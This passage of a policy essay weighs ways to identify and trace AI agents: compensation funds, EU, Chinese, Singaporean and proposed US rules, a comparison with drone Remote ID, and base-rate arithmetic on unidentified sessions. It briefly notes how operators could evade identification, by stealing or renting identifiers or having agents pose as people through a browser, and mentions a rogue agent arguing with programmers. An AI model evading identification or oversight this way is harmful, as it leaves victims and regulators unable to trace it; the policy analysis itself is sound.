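The arrangement works because nearly all drivers must have insurance, an injury is usually easy to verify, and the accident happened in a particular country. It also includes precautions against fraud. EU countries may refuse to pay for property damage by an unidentified vehicle unless somebody was seriously hurt in the same accident. Some American states require physical contact with the unidentified car before an insurer must pay, so that a driver who hits a tree cannot blame an invented vehicle.

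An agent fund would lack most of these conditions. Operators have no general duty to insure, so the money would probably have to come from a charge on vendors and hosting providers. Careful customers would then pay for harm caused by careless ones, and people who run agents on their own machines would pay nothing. The fund would also need a rule for cases where an agent in one country harms someone in another.

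Proving claims may be harder than paying for them. If a fund paid 10,000 claims a year at an average of £2,000, the £20 million total would cost each of 10 million paying accounts £2 a year. But a shop with a broken server could blame an unknown agent, and someone could run an agent against their own business and claim the loss. Investigators would have to establish that an agent caused the damage, which is easier than finding its operator but still uncertain. For small claims, the investigation could cost more than the payment.

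The Directive already lets EU countries use existing compensation schemes, or create new ones, for victims of defective products who have nobody able to pay them. These schemes should preferably not use public money. A country could start with a fund limited to individuals' injuries and serious losses. It would be affordable and comparatively hard to defraud, but it would not compensate the bicycle-parts firm.

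## What a legal duty to identify agents would catch and miss

The main rules and proposals on agent identity in late 2026 would not have required the retailer's price monitor to identify its operator to the bicycle-parts firm. Each covers a narrow situation, such as an agent talking to a person or using a very large platform.

| Measure | Who must comply | What they must show, and to whom | What happens on breach |
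|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1), applicable since August 2026 | Providers of AI systems that deal directly with people | That the system is an AI and, for agents, whom it acts for, to the person it is dealing with | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025 | Online services that generate or carry AI content | A visible label to readers, and the provider's name or code in the file's metadata | Penalties under existing internet laws |
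| Singapore's framework for agents, January 2026 | Nobody; it is voluntary | An identity for each agent, inside the organisation that runs it | Nothing |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, a US bill | Mainly federal agencies and their contractors | Who built and operates each agent, to the organisation whose network it is on | Bidders could lose contracts |
| AI AGENT Act, a US bill | Agent providers that want access to large platforms | A registration with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which platforms can check | Refusal of access, removal from the register, fines |

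### Duties and proposals

The AI Act never uses the word "agent", as Conventus Law points out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) go further than the Act by saying that an agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If the provider cannot tell in advance whether its agent will deal with people, the agent should identify itself as an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person.

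The guidelines are not binding, so a company could argue in court that the Act does not oblige its agent to name anybody. But Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* explains that the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

The European rule could catch an agent like MJ Rathbun, which argued with programmers in public comments. The guidelines list coding agents and social-media bots among the covered systems, and free open-source systems are not exempt. But the duty falls on the provider, and it is unclear whether the provider would be the developers of OpenClaw or the person who set up the agent. Providers may also choose how the agent discloses the information. If the agent does this in an ordinary sentence, an operator who controls its instructions can have it give a false name.

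Article 50(1) would not help the parts firm, because the price monitor fetched pages from a server and did not interact with a person. It would not help Hugging Face either, because the intruders were attacking machines.

China's rules concern content and accounts. The code in the metadata identifies the company that generated the content, not its customer. But Chinese services must also check users' real identities before letting them post, and the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to help the police investigate crimes. The police should therefore be able to link a post to a named person fairly quickly, including when the post criticises the government.

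Singapore's framework recommends tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a user or a department, so that someone inside the organisation is answerable for it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a similar starting point in its February 2026 concept paper on adapting existing sign-in and authorisation standards to the agents that companies use. Practices like these would have helped OpenAI, where many workloads shared one credential, but they do less for an outsider. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that an organisation can control its own agents and agree rules with its partners, but no central authority governs the agents that meet on the open internet.

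The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct NIST to write standards for finding every agent on a network and verifying who built and operates it, with evidence that is "not just a vendor's word", according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would stay voluntary for most organisations. The parts firm could follow them fully and still learn nothing about a visiting agent whose operator ignored them.

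Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) comes closest to a registration rule, though its main purpose is competition. Platforms with more than 50 million American customers would have to let people choose an outside agent to shop, post or manage an account for them. The agent's provider would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use the platform's interface. People who run an agent only for themselves count as providers, so a hobbyist would have to register too. When setting fines, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation.

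At first, the register might contain little that an investigator could rely on. The draft allows the FTC to accept providers' own statements, which the agency or a certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate. Agents would have to keep real-time records of their actions, but the duty is to show those records to the user, not to someone the agent has harmed.

Operators could also avoid the register altogether by having their agents control a person's browser, and those with something to hide presumably would. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill, which Warner introduced in July, is written for agents that enter a platform through a separate "door". It does not deal with agents that appear to the platform as the person whose browser they control.

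Other lawmakers have focused on who should pay. Senator Josh Hawley plans a bill that would make AI firms liable for harm caused by recklessly designing an agent, and users liable for harm caused by recklessly deploying one, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A victim of reckless design could then sue the firm without finding the user, but would still need to know which firm made the agent. At the hearing where Hawley promoted the bill, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers and warned that hacking laws can fail because they require proof of intent. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. The White House had just announced voluntary commitments by AI executives, which President Trump called "morally binding".

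### How agents differ from drones

Remote ID is the closest existing model for a compulsory agent identifier, but it relies on some conditions that do not hold for agents.

| | Small drone | AI agent | Effect on identifying agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical presence | One object in one place, which people nearby may see or hear | A program that may use several machines at once | Harder |
| Number and lifetime | One aircraft makes many short flights | One operator may run thousands, for seconds or for days | Harder |
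| Cost of making another | Often hundreds of pounds | Almost nothing to start one, though running it costs money | Harder |
| Who manufactures it | A few companies, plus hobbyists | Anyone can assemble one, but a few vendors run the strongest models | Easier if hosted, harder if self-hosted |
| Wreckage | Remains if the drone crashes | None, but vendors and platforms may have logs | Easier while the logs exist |
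| Whether a checkpoint can refuse entry | Rarely, because the sky is open | Yes, a website can decline any request | Easier |
| Whether the controller must be near | Usually nearby in practice | No, the operator can be in another country | Harder |

Police can use a drone's broadcast even without a registry, because the pilot is usually close enough for an officer to walk over. An AI agent's operator could be anywhere, so the value of the agent's identifier would depend entirely on the record it leads to and how quickly someone can look it up.

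Agents are easy to copy, which also makes a register of individual agents hard to maintain. By the time an official had approved an entry, the agent might have finished its work and stopped. Registering operators would be more practical. The EU does this for drones, giving each operator one number for all their aircraft. The operator's own software or a vendor could then issue a separate code for each running agent.

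The main advantage of an identifier rule for agents over one for drones is that websites can serve as checkpoints. A drone without Remote ID can still fly over a stadium, and stopping it takes special equipment and legal authority. An agent gets nothing from a website until the server responds, so a site could enforce the rule by refusing requests that lack an identifier, without knowing who the operator is. But sites also serve people, who carry no such identifier, so a rejected agent can come back disguised as a person.

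Investigators can partly rely on vendor logs in place of the wreckage they would use to trace a drone. A drone that flies home usually leaves the police nothing to examine, but a hosted agent leaves a record with its vendor even when everything goes as its operator planned. However, the vendor may delete that record within 30 days, whereas a downed drone stays where it landed until somebody removes it.

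### What a missing identifier means

A website that sees no identifier has to decide how suspicious to be. Suppose that it receives 100,000 agent sessions in a week and that 1% of them are malicious. Suppose also that 95% of the benign sessions and 10% of the malicious ones carry a valid identifier. Of the sessions without one, 4,950 are benign and 900 are malicious, so the malicious share is

900 / (900 + 4,950) ≈ 15%.

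If only 60% of benign sessions carry an identifier, 39,600 benign sessions lack one, and the share falls to

900 / (900 + 39,600) ≈ 2%.

The table adds two further levels of compliance.

| Benign sessions with an identifier | Malicious share of unidentified sessions | Benign sessions refused for each malicious one, if the site refuses all unidentified sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8% | 55 |
| 60% | 2.2% | 44 |
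| 95% | 15% | 5.5 |
| 99% | 48% | 1.1 |

A missing identifier is therefore weak evidence that an operator is dishonest until nearly all honest operators comply. The slow uptake of Remote ID suggests this could take years, so it seems wise to plan for compliance closer to 60% than to 95%.

Even at 95%, most unidentified sessions are harmless. A 15% chance of malice might justify slowing a session down or asking for a further check, but it would not justify accusing anyone. It also doesn't help an investigator find the operator.

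A valid identifier looks more informative, because only about 0.1% of the identified sessions in the first example are malicious. That figure depends on identifiers being hard for malicious operators to get. If they stole or rented enough to cover half their sessions, the malicious share would rise to about 0.5% among identified sessions and fall from 15% to 9% among unidentified ones.

A duty to identify agents would probably do more to trace accidents than to catch criminals. An identifier is most likely to expose careless operators like the retailer in the bicycle-parts example, which counts as benign in this calculation because it wanted only prices. Such operators have little reason to avoid the rule, and when their agents misbehave, victims have a name or code to report.

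### Three ways to design the duty

Lawmakers could require agents to show an identifier to everyone, let sites demand one before risky actions, or leave agents unlabelled and require vendors to answer tracing requests. Each would work in different cases.

| Case | Identifier shown to everyone | Identifier demanded before risky actions | Tracing duty on vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless price monitor | Works if the retailer complies | Does not apply, because reading prices is not a risky action | Works if the model read distinctive text and the vendor kept it |
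| MJ Rathbun | Works if its operator complies | Works if GitHub demands an identifier before an agent posts | Good chance, because the vendor could search for the long post |
| Malicious operator, hosted model | Operator leaves it off or copies one | May lead to a stolen or rented identity | Sometimes works |
| Malicious operator, self-hosted model | Operator leaves it off or copies one | May lead to a stolen or rented identity | Does not work |

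The case for a public identifier is that anyone affected could act on it immediately. Chan and colleagues point out that people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. They cite HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, as a precedent for voluntary adoption. It gradually became normal without central enforcement because browsers, search engines and other organisations pushed for it.

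HTTPS is only a partly reassuring precedent. It protects a site's own visitors, which gives the owner a reason to adopt it, but the operator of a price monitor gains little by being identifiable to a site that would serve it anyway. Some supporters of public identifiers also have a commercial interest in them. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, and Infoblox, which wants agent discovery built on the domain name system, both back the Stop Rogue AI Act.

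Chocron and colleagues take the opposing view that victims should be able to trace an agent without its operator being continuously exposed. A public identifier affects every user all the time so that investigators can trace a few, much as Remote ID shows strangers where every drone pilot is standing. For ordinary browsing, this objection seems stronger than the case for a public identifier. Sites learn little from a missing label while compliance is low, and the people most likely to label their agents are those with nothing to hide from an investigator.

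Requiring identifiers only at checkpoints, which is close to what Chan and colleagues recommend, avoids much of this drawback. By refusing payments without an identifier, a bank can ensure that almost all the payments it processes have one, even if few agents carry identifiers elsewhere. The operator of an honest shopping agent then has an immediate reason to get one.

The main objection is that whoever controls the checkpoint can keep out competitors. Senator Mark Warner shares this worry, and his office's summary of the bill, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), warns of "a market dominated by a few major players". The draft therefore requires a platform that turns an agent away on security or privacy grounds to report its reasons to the FTC. The agent's provider would get time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days, and could appeal. These protections are sensible for a company with lawyers, but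 a student with one agent might give up. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* raises a practical objection, arguing that prerequisites for the bill, including protection for privacy and security, are not yet in place.

Checkpoints also miss harm that an agent can cause without needing permission. The parts firm had no reason to ask for identification before showing a price, and once its server was overloaded, asking would have added to the load.

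A tracing duty could reach operators who would never register. It could also save investigators time, because if vendors had to answer a standard request, investigators would not have to negotiate access separately for each incident. Chocron and colleagues use reports of software vulnerabilities to show how quickly investigators could fall behind. These reports rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST added details to nearly 42,000 of them in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but its backlog still grew.

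The AI Kill Switch Act, which Congress has considered, comes close to a duty to identify agents. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to suspend risky accounts and shut models down, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's office. A company can suspend an account only after working out which one is responsible, so lawmakers could reasonably add a duty to search for it. They would also have to require vendors to keep session text long enough for the search, because otherwise a vendor could truthfully answer every request by saying it had deleted the session.

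The business customers who objected when Anthropic began keeping their data for 30 days would also resist that requirement. Their objection is serious, because a vendor would have to hold millions of innocent customers' documents in case one session caused harm. Canary searches also produce false matches, and a government could use the same search to find out who had asked a model about a banned book. Judges would need to approve requests for names, and vendors would need to publish how many requests they receive.

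A tracing duty would not cover self-hosted agents, so some malicious operators might switch from vendors to self-hosting. Identity checks would still apply to them, since a bank can refuse an unidentified payment wherever the model runs. The best combination is probably to require tracing for hosted agents and identity checks for payments and mass messaging, and to keep public identifiers voluntary.
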